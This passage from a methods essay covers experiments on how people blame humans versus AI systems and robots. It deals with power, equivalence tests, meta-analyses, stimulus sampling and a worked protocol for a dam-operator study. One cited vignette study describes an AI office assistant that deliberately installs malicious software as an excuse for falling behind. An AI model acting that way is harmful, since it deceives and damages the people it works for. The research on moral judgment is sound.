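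|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 7% | 11% | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 250 | 20% | 0.5% | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 27% | 0.2% | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 250 | 92% | Almost none | 0.31 |

With 40 people per group, an estimate has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. Significant results therefore average more than 0.5 whether the true effect is 0.1 or 0.3, so their size is a poor guide to the true effect. If journals mostly publish significant results, the first published estimate of an effect will usually be too large, and accurate replications will look like failures.

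A researcher planning a replication should therefore assume a smaller effect than the original study reported. For the chute story, a study needs 85 people per agent to detect an effect as large as the American estimate from 2016 (0.43), and 273 to detect one as large as the later estimate (0.24).

### Significant for one choice but not the other

Researchers often find a significant agent effect in one condition but not in another, and conclude that the two conditions differ. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern warned against this inference in 2006. Researchers can establish a difference only by comparing the two effects directly, as with the labels for decision-making software.

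In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, Starr, Malle and Williams (2021) used a version of the mine train story in which the repairman asks an assistant, either a human or a robot, whether he should switch the train. Participants blamed the robot more than the human for the advice, by 1.87 points out of 10 when the advice was not to switch and by 0.86 points when it was to switch.

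Starr and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit a model with an effect than one without it. They treated values between one third and 3 as inconclusive. The Bayes factor was about 70 for the first gap and 0.7 for the second. They also tested directly whether the two gaps differ (the interaction), and that result was inconclusive too, with a Bayes factor of 0.44. The study therefore doesn't establish that robots get extra blame only for recommending inaction. The gaps differ by 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 2.4, calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the paper.

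That difference is about a third of a standard deviation, so a reliable test would need roughly 300 people per version, but Starr and colleagues had only 71 to 77. They recruited 555 people and assigned two-thirds of them to the robot versions because they expected many to reject the robot as a target of blame. After all exclusions, they kept about 40% of those who read about a robot and 80% of those who read about a human. At those rates, a researcher who needs 349 usable answers per version has to recruit about 2,600 people.

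### Telling "no effect" from "not enough data"

A non-significant result doesn't show that an effect is absent or too small to matter. For that, a researcher needs an equivalence test.

The researcher first decides what size of difference would matter, for example 10 percentage points, and then tests whether the data rule out differences at least that large in both directions. With the usual 5% threshold for each direction, this is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −10 and 10 points.

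Chen and Xie's study found identical permissibility figures for the repairman and the robot, and the 90% interval for the difference extends 6.7 points to either side of zero. The result therefore passes an equivalence test with a 10-point margin but fails one with a 5-point margin. With the same percentages but 40 people per group, the interval would have extended nearly 17 points to either side. The result would then have failed both tests, and the right conclusion would have been that there wasn't enough data.

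The researcher has to choose the limit before seeing the data, because with a wide enough limit almost any null result would count as showing a negligible effect. Narrower limits require larger samples. If there is truly no difference, a study needs about 429 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 0.2 standard deviations, and about 1,713 per group for 0.1.

This matters for Meier and colleagues' conclusion that people hold autonomous machines to the same moral standards as humans. They found that breaking a norm increased blame, and that the increase did not differ between human and machine. The second finding concerns an interaction, so how strongly it supports equal standards depends on the width of the interval around that interaction. Their three studies averaged about 210 people. If 210 people each gave one rating in a two-by-two design, the interval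 would extend more than 0.5 standard deviations to either side. It would be narrower if each person rated both agents.

### Many measures and a plan made in advance

A researcher who measures blame, wrongness, permissibility and morality has four chances to find an agent effect. If there is no real effect and the measures are independent, the probability that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19%. Moral judgments correlate, which lowers this figure, but other choices raise it. The researcher could keep or drop people who refuse to blame a robot, and test action, inaction or the average of both. With four measures, that makes 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible analyses.

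*Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* used those four measures. In the trolley story, the agent effect was significant for blame (p = 0.001) and morality (p = 0.033) in the first experiment, and for permissibility (p = 0.010) in the third. The simplest correction for multiple tests, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. With four tests the threshold is 0.0125, so blame and permissibility remain significant but morality does not. But participants in the third experiment also judged the footbridge story, and counting those four tests as well lowers the threshold to 0.00625, so permissibility is no longer significant either.

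A researcher can keep such choices from depending on the results by preregistering the study, which means filing a dated plan that names the main measure, the comparison, the exclusion rules and the sample size. Naming one main measure also saves money, because correcting for tests on four measures requires about 42% more participants for the same power. The researcher can still report the other measures as exploratory.

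Preregistration doesn't make a study larger or its story more typical, and it didn't make the results of the euthanasia experiments consistent.

### Different teams, opposite answers

The best evidence of how much the materials matter comes from outside the study of machines. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) gave the same five research questions to 15 teams, most of which wrote their own materials without seeing each other's work or the original results. The researchers randomly assigned about 7,500 people among the resulting 64 sets of materials, then repeated the project with about 7,500 more. Most comparisons had about 300 people per version, so chance alone can't explain large disagreements.

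For four of the five questions, different teams' materials produced significant effects in opposite directions. The narrowest range of effects Landy and colleagues found for any question was −0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations. The table shows the four questions they analysed as differences between averages. The last two columns give τ, the standard deviation of the true effects across sets of materials.

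| Hypothesis | Average effect, both samples (95% confidence interval) | τ, first sample | τ, second sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| People trust negotiators less after an extreme first offer | 0.82 (0.55 to 1.08) | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| People praise someone who works without needing the money | 0.29 (0.18 to 0.39) | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| League rules matter more than the law in judgments of doping | 0.05 (−0.02 to 0.13) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
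| People admit to automatic prejudice | 0.00 (−0.19 to 0.19) | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The fifth hypothesis, that people who judge by rules rather than consequences are happier, got almost no support (a correlation of 0.04).

The test of the needless-work hypothesis most resembles studies of the agent effect, because people read about someone's behaviour and judge that person morally. The average effect in the first sample was 0.33, with a τ of 0.30. If true effects follow a bell curve, about one set of materials in seven would have a true effect in the opposite direction, even though the hypothesis is right on average.

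Running the same materials again on a second sample gave much more consistent results. The effects in the two samples correlated at 0.92, partly because some hypotheses had larger effects than others. Even so, 13 of the 44 significant results were not significant in the second sample, and 6 of the 20 non-significant ones became significant.

Bad study design doesn't seem to explain the disagreement between teams. The results were similar when Landy and colleagues left out the 18 sets of materials that independent scientists had rated least informative, and no team consistently produced larger effects than the others. Scientists who saw only the materials and sample sizes partly predicted the results, and the correlation between their average forecast and the observed effect was 0.71. Asking colleagues to forecast the result of each story before running a study could therefore be informative.

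None of the five hypotheses involved a machine, so τ for agent effects could be larger or smaller. The teams also had to use short online questionnaires, which should have made their results more alike than if they had been free to use any method.

### Pooling the results

A meta-analysis averages the estimates from different studies, giving more weight to the more precise ones. This is a better way to settle a disputed question than counting how many studies found a significant effect. If ten studies with 27% power investigate the same real effect, only about three will find it, so someone relying on the count would think the effect doesn't seem to exist.

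The three samples in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot* gave estimates of 0.24, 0.30 and 0.42 for the extra blame for inaction. The standard deviation of these estimates is 0.09, and chance alone would produce about 0.12 with samples of this size, so there is no sign that the true effect differed between the samples. Counting significant results would make them look inconsistent, because 0.30 and 0.42 are significant and 0.24 is not. A weighted average gives about 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.20 to 0.47. All three samples read about the same kind of mine accident, so this average may not apply to other stories.

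When true effects vary between studies, researchers need to report two intervals with the average. The confidence interval shows how precisely they know the average, and the prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new study is likely to fall.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, on whether people prefer AI or humans. It proposes that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and the task doesn't need tailoring to the individual. In those cases the average preference for AI was 0.27 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases the average preference for humans was 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). Its supplement gives separate results for four kinds of task, shown here with eight outliers removed. Negative numbers mean that people preferred humans.

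| AI seen as more capable | Individual tailoring needed | Average effect | 80% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

Three of the four prediction intervals include zero, so knowing a new study's task type often isn't enough to predict the direction of its result with confidence. The preference for AI was also stronger in between-subjects studies than in within-subjects ones. That fits the concern that showing people both agents changes their answers, but the two kinds of study may differ in other ways.

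Most of these studies measured preference, trust or acceptance. A few, including those by Bigman and Gray, presented moral decisions, but the results bear mainly on whether people want a machine to decide, and much less on how they judge its decision afterwards. The same applies to Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela's (2025) meta-analysis of consumers' responses, which found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 across 440 effects. They argue that the aversion is often an artefact of how researchers study it. Only 13 of their effects concerned robots, according to the project's *Descriptive Statistics* page.

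*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) pooled 468 effects from 146 studies that compared how people responded to human and artificial partners that performed equally well. Participants held artificial partners less responsible for outcomes than human partners, by 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.72) across 12 studies. They also behaved less morally towards artificial partners or felt less guilt, by 0.38 standard deviations, but trusted them about as much as they trusted human partners.

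The responsibility result varied widely between studies, and about 82% of the variance in estimates reflected real differences rather than chance. The gap was 0.63 in nine online studies where people imagined the interaction, and 0.19 (interval −0.21 to 0.59) in three laboratory studies where the interaction took place. Zhou and colleagues tested this difference directly and found it significant (p = 0.007). This suggests that written scenarios might overstate how readily people excuse machines. But all the imagined interactions were online and all the real ones were in laboratories, so either feature could explain the difference, and there were only three laboratory studies.

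The lower responsibility for machines matches what Kneer and Christen found for the AI pilot. But Zhou and colleagues included only studies in which participants took part in the interaction, whereas readers of a vignette judge something that happened to other people. Their measure of responsibility also combined credit with blame, and none of the studies used generative AI.

No published meta-analysis appears to cover vignette experiments in which people judge how a human and a machine treat others. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026) covers 36 studies of what leads people to see machines as moral agents, but it treats blame as only an indirect sign that they do.

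A pooled analysis of the vignette experiments should estimate blame for action and blame for inaction separately, because the two effects can be opposite. In the 2015 mine train experiment they were, and averaging them would give −1.5 points, close to zero. The analysis should also separate norm judgments from blame. It should group results by story, so that repeated experiments with the same story about a comatose patient don't count as independent evidence about medicine.

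## A protocol worked through from question to report

Researchers could use the following invented study to test whether people blame an AI system more than a human for failing to act. In each story, someone on duty can prevent a serious harm only by causing a lesser one. For example, a dam operator sees that the wall is about to give way. Opening the floodgates would save a village but destroy a farm. The operator is either a human or an AI system, and either opens the gates or leaves them shut.

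| Step | Decision | Reason | Sign that it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Quantity | Compare the AI–human gap in blame for holding back with the gap for acting | People might blame an AI more for everything | Any result would support the claim |
| 2. Measure | Blame, from 0 to 100 | Blame and wrongness can give different answers | The paper's headline rests on another measure |
| 3. Agents | Three matched pairs of descriptions, assigned at random | Readers guess what a story leaves out | The effect appears with only one pair |
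| 4. Stories | 16 stories from a stated population, each with both endings | A single story may be unusual | One or two stories produce the whole effect |
| 5. Assignment | One agent per person, with the other agent afterwards | Comparing agents may change the ratings | People guess the comparison before their first rating |
| 6. Refusals | The same rule for both agents | Dropping people from one group can create an effect | The rule determines the direction of the result |
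| 7. Pilot | Ask other readers what they pictured | Identical words can suggest different abilities | Readers trust one agent's judgment more |
| 8. Plan | Preregister steps 1 to 7 and the analysis | Later choices can favour a result | The paper's exclusions aren't in the plan |
| 9. Analysis | Treat stories and people as random samples | Otherwise the confidence interval is too narrow | The degrees of freedom are close to the number of people, not stories |
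| 10. Report | Give the average, the spread and each story's result | An average can hide reversals | Readers can't tell what to expect from a new story |

### What would count against the claim

The main quantity is an interaction:

(AI's blame − human's blame, for holding back) − (AI's blame − human's blame, for acting)

The researchers measure the difference in standard deviations of individual ratings and set 0.3 as the smallest difference that matters. If the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above zero, they will conclude that holding back counts more against an AI than against a human. If the 90% interval lies entirely below 0.3, they will reject the claim that the difference is large enough to matter. Any other result is inconclusive.

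A positive interaction alone wouldn't show that people blame the AI more for failing to act. They might blame both agents equally for failing to act, but blame the AI less for acting. The researchers will therefore also report the gap in blame between the two agents for failing to act. They will say that people blame the AI more for this only if both the interaction and the gap are above zero.

### Descriptions and stories

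The first pair of descriptions mentions only that a human or an AI system is on duty. The second adds that the agent has not misjudged an emergency in five years. The third keeps that detail and adds that the agent alone makes the decision.

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) reports two experiments that show why it is risky to rely on one description of an agent. In both, an office assistant either followed normal procedure or deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. In the first, with 720 people, participants judged an unnamed chatbot assistant more harshly than a human personal assistant. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant had a name and was described only as "an AI" or "a human", and participants judged the AI less harshly than the human. The change in description may have caused the reversal, but the participants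 and some of the questions were also different. Randomising the descriptions within one experiment would have separated these explanations.

The researchers take their stories from five years of published accident reports in transport, energy, medicine and manufacturing. They keep the cases in which someone noticed the danger in time, could have prevented the accident by causing a lesser harm, and had a job that an AI system could plausibly do. They then draw four at random from each industry and write both endings for each case. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* recommends a reproducible draw like this because researchers usually choose their materials unsystematically and don't document how, which makes confounds likely.

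Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues for the same method but disputes the usual reason for sampling, which is to make the tested stories resemble untested ones. On this view, researchers should instead choose materials to make sure that the intended difference causes the result. Wells and Windschitl, in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation*, similarly warn that too few materials can undermine a study's claim about what it measures, as well as how widely it applies.

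In the dam story, for instance, readers may assume that an AI could open the gates faster than a human. An assumption specific to one story is less likely to explain the average result of 16 varied stories. But if readers assume the AI is faster in every story, adding stories won't help, and the researchers will have to state how quickly each agent can act.

### Checking readers and handling refusals

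The researchers ask 384 pilot readers, 24 per story, to describe the agent they pictured and estimate the chance that it judged the danger correctly. Half the readers of each story read about one agent and half about the other, and nobody learns what the agent did. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average difference between agents has a margin of error of 5 points across all stories and 20 points for a single story. The pilot can therefore show whether the descriptions match overall, but not whether they match in every story.

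In the main study, participants can click "can't deserve blame" instead of using the slider, whichever agent they read about. Suppose people willing to judge the AI give it 50 points of blame for holding back and 40 for acting, while the human gets 40 for each. The interaction is 10 points. If 20% of those who read about the AI click "can't deserve blame" and the researchers score their answers as zero, the AI's averages fall to 40 and 32. The AI and the human now get equal blame for holding back, but the interaction falls only to 8 points.

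The researchers' question is about people in general, so their main analysis scores refusals as zero. A week before the experiment, they also ask every participant whether an AI can deserve blame. They then repeat the analysis using only the participants who said yes, in both the human and AI groups.

### How many people and how many stories

The main analysis uses each person's first rating only. With *n* people for each combination of agent and ending, and *J* stories, the variance of the estimated interaction is

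4σ²/*n* + τ²/*J*

Here σ is the standard deviation of individual ratings, and τ is the standard deviation of the true interaction across stories. The researchers assume σ = 1 and τ = 0.2.

For 80% power to detect an interaction of 0.3, the standard error can be at most 0.3/2.8 = 0.107, which means a variance of 0.01148. With 16 stories, differences between stories account for 0.2²/16 = 0.0025 of this, leaving 0.00898. The study therefore needs 4/0.00898, or about 446, people per combination, for a total of 1,784.

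With one story, differences between stories alone contribute 0.04, more than three times the total allowed, so even an infinite number of participants would give only 32% power.

The calculation is slightly optimistic because it treats τ as known. The researchers have to estimate τ from their 16 stories, which leaves 15 degrees of freedom and reduces the power with 1,784 people to about 75%. The table shows how many people are needed for 80% power.

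| Stories | People needed if τ is known | People needed if τ has to be estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| 4 | 10,816 | No number is enough |
| 8 | 2,472 | About 4,700 |
| 16 | 1,784 | About 2,130 |
| 32 | 1,568 | About 1,680 |

The researchers aim for 34 people in each of the 64 versions (16 stories, two agents and two endings), or 2,176 people. Manoli and colleagues lost 16% of their first sample to incomplete answers and failed checks. At that rate, the researchers need to recruit about 2,600 people. If there is no interaction, a final sample of 2,176 also gives them about a 90% chance of ruling out one as large as 0.3.

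The sample is too small to compare the three pairs of descriptions precisely. The estimate for each pair would be uncertain by about 0.3 in either direction, so the study could detect only large differences between pairs.

### Reporting the result

Suppose the estimated interaction is 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.46, and the estimate of τ is 0.2. On average, holding back counts more against the AI. But the 95% prediction interval for a new story runs from about −0.2 to 0.7, and in roughly one story in nine the true interaction would be negative. A paper that reported only the average would make the effect look more consistent across stories than it is.

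The paper should also include a chart of the result for each story, which Simonsohn calls a stimulus plot. With 136 readers per story, each result has a margin of error of about 0.7. The chart can reveal one extreme story that produces the whole average, but it can't reliably rank the stories.

The second ratings, in which participants judge the other agent in the same story, go into a separate analysis.

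A laboratory that repeats the study should use new stories as well as new participants. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends this because the original result may depend on peculiarities of the materials. It also notes that a replication often needs more materials than the original study to have enough statistical power.

### Varying many features at once

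The invented study varies only the agent, the ending, the description and the story. In *Metastudies for robust tests of theory*, Baribault, Donkin and colleagues (2018) varied many more features of an experiment on perception. A letter on the screen told participants to favour speed or accuracy, and they then had to click on a target. An earlier study had reported that people followed this instruction even when the letter appeared too briefly for them to notice it.

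Six laboratories randomly varied more than a dozen features, including colours, symbols and timings. The settings changed with every block of trials, so 346 people produced up to 4,844 small experiments. Timing affected the results, but colours and symbols made little difference. The hidden letter had an effect only at settings where people could identify it at least 68% of the time, which suggests that the original effect wasn't subliminal.

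Moral judgments are harder to study this way because a person can judge a robot for the first time only once, whereas each participant in the letter experiment completed 14 blocks of trials. A simpler version is to randomise minor details in every story, such as names, places and the number of people at risk.

*Features of Moral Consideration for Artificial Entities*, by Ladak, Harris and Anthis, used a many-feature design to study attitudes to machines. The researchers varied 11 features at random, and 1,163 people rated an average of 26 profiles each. The ability to express emotions and the ability to make moral judgments had the largest effects. But participants rated how wrong it would be to harm the machine, not how much blame it deserved. Anyone who reads 26 profiles can also see which features are being varied.

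*Beyond playing 20 questions with nature* (Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) proposes an even more ambitious approach. Researchers map every feature that might matter and treat each possible experiment as a point on the map. Eight yes/no features give 2⁸ = 256 possible experiments, and 20 give over a million, so researchers can usually test only a sample. They then build a model that predicts the results at the untested points and check it with new experiments.

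In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand and colleagues applied the idea to an old dispute about whether letting players punish each other makes groups better off. They tested 360 combinations of 14 features of the game with 7,100 people. Punishment raised payoffs by up to 43% in some settings and cut them by up to 44% in others. The resulting models predicted new experiments better than laypeople or experts did. Nobody appears to have studied blame for machines on a similar scale.

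Researchers can also start from existing experiments. *ExAtlas* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that maps past studies and tests whether their effects combine to predict the result of another study. If they don't, the system proposes a "bridge" experiment. A bridge between the mine train and the comatose patient might be a hospital story in which switching off one patient's life support saves four others.

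### Objections to the larger designs

The obvious objection is cost. Almaatouq and colleagues estimate that a typical paper takes about $100,000 of labour but only $1,000 of data collection. Over decades, a field can spend tens of millions of dollars exploring about 100 points, which they think one large study could cover for about $2 million. These figures are rough, and a saving to the field as a whole doesn't help a small laboratory pay for the study. Almaatouq and colleagues reply that laboratories can share software and divide the points among themselves.

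Other critics object that a statistical model fitted to many results isn't a theory. Almaatouq and colleagues answer that theories should be judged mainly by how well they predict new experiments, and concede that their approach puts accuracy ahead of a sense of understanding. A model that predicted which stories favour humans would be an advance in studying the agent effect, even if it couldn't explain why they do. But someone who wanted to change how people assign blame would still need to know the cause.

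Random combinations of features can also be unrealistic. Researchers should exclude those that make no sense, such as a newly installed AI with 20 years' experience. An AI surgeon working without supervision is unusual but possible. Almaatouq and colleagues defend testing unusual cases because conditions change, but agree that researchers who want to generalise to present-day situations should sample realistic ones.

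A map can also make two experiments look comparable when they aren't. In a commentary on the proposal, the philosopher Eugene Vaynberg and three colleagues point out that researchers may use the same word, such as "responsibility", for different concepts. In that case, putting their studies on one map won't reconcile them.

### Agreeing on the test beforehand

Some commentators on the proposal recommend adversarial collaborations, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. In the dam study, a team that expects extra blame for an AI's inaction could choose eight stories, and a team that expects no extra blame could choose the other eight. Both teams would predict the result for each story before data collection. Other commentators suggest meetings at which researchers commit to the features, the measures and what each result would mean. These commitments make it harder for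 the losing side to say afterwards that the study left out a crucial feature.

The researchers could also submit the study as a registered report. A journal reviews the plan before data collection and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researchers follow the plan. This prevents a null result from going unpublished, which preregistration alone doesn't do.

*Choice Bracketing revisited* is a registered report that repeated seven studies of decision-making. The original studies used separate samples, but the replication gave all seven scenarios to the same participants in random order. With this design, researchers can't easily blame inattentive participants when some results replicate and others don't.

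The same approach would also work for the mine train, the drone strike and the comatose patient. Each participant should read about only humans or only machines, so that nobody compares the agents.

### Checking a published study

Readers can turn the ten steps into questions about a paper. The table applies them to the mine train study by Chen and Xie.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What would refute the claim? | They tested for differences but set no limit below which a difference would be negligible |
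| 2. Is there one main measure? | No, there are two: whether the act is permissible and whether the agent should do it |
| 3. Do the agent descriptions match? | Not fully: the robot is "advanced" and "state-of-the-art", but the repairman gets no praise |
| 4. How many stories are there? | One |
| 5. Did each person judge one agent? | Yes, with no second judgment |
| 6. How did they handle refusals? | They kept all 1,002 people, who had to answer yes or no |
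| 7. Did they check what readers pictured? | They report no pilot, but every version had an illustration of the human or robot |
| 8. Did they follow a plan? | They preregistered the main tests and labelled the other analyses exploratory |
| 9. Did they treat stories as a sample? | No, because there was only one |
| 10. Did they report the spread between stories? | No, for the same reason |

The study supports the narrow claim that, among Americans on Prolific, mentioning the engineers lowers approval of the robot sacrificing one miner. Random assignment and the preregistered tests make this claim credible for the mine train scenario.

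The study didn't measure blame, and it can't show how mentioning engineers affects judgments in other stories. If that effect had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across stories, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect would run from a drop of about 30 points to a rise of about 12.

Chen and Xie go further than their data in one part of the abstract, where they write that participants reasoned in a "markedly more deontological" way, relying more on rules and less on consequences, when they judged the programmed robot or its engineers. The data support this better for the engineers than for the programmed robot. In the exploratory analysis of written answers, participants appealed to consequences in 72.7% of explanations about the plain robot, 67.6% about the repairman, 65.1% about the programmed robot and 60.6% about the engineers. The programmed robot was therefore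 only 2.5 points below the repairman.
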